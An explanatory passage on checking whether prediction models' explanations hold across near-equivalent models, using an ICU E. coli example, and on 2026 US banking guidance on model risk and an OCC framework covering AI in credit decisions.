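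This test improves on explaining the best model once, but Zhang and colleagues don't define a "substantial" change in rank or say whether researchers should retrain the model on each resample. Without retraining, the test measures only sampling noise and differences between groups of patients, and a model could pass even if the next-best model gave completely different reasons. In the paper's main example, a study built eight models to predict *E. coli* infection in intensive care and explained only the best, a support vector machine with an AUROC of 0.745 (95% confidence interval 0.726 to 0.764). If any of the other seven performed about as well, readers would need its top features too.

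Zhang and colleagues also fail a model if its explanations depend mainly on features with no plausible mechanism. This test makes sense for research into causes but is too strict when a model is used only for prediction.

Reporting standards cover much of the information needed for such a comparison. According to Zhang and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for publishing studies of clinical prediction models, requires researchers to justify their choice of model and report how they built and tuned it, but focuses on reporting methods completely rather than on how to produce explanations. Researchers could therefore follow it closely and still report the reasons from only one model. Adding a table of the top features of each near-equivalent model would take little extra work, since researchers have usually trained several already.

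New US guidance on managing model risk leaves banks a lot of freedom. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, which banks had used for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the other two federal bank regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and expects it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, which would include ordinary credit-scoring models.

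The guidance is not binding. regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank therefore faces no penalty under this guidance if it never compares explanations across models, but it still has a separate legal duty to give accurate reasons. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based. Under that approach, a bank could justify checking a model used to refuse thousands of mortgages more thoroughly than one used to choose which customers get a leaflet.

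On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners to judge how banks use what it calls "super intelligence". The framework (OCC, 2026) covers credit decisions and has sections on human oversight, testing, documentation and independent challenge. Whether it applies to a conventional scoring model depends on how examiners interpret its definition of super intelligence. A bank that had recorded its thresholds, its rejected models and its reasons for referring cases to people would at least have records to show an examiner.
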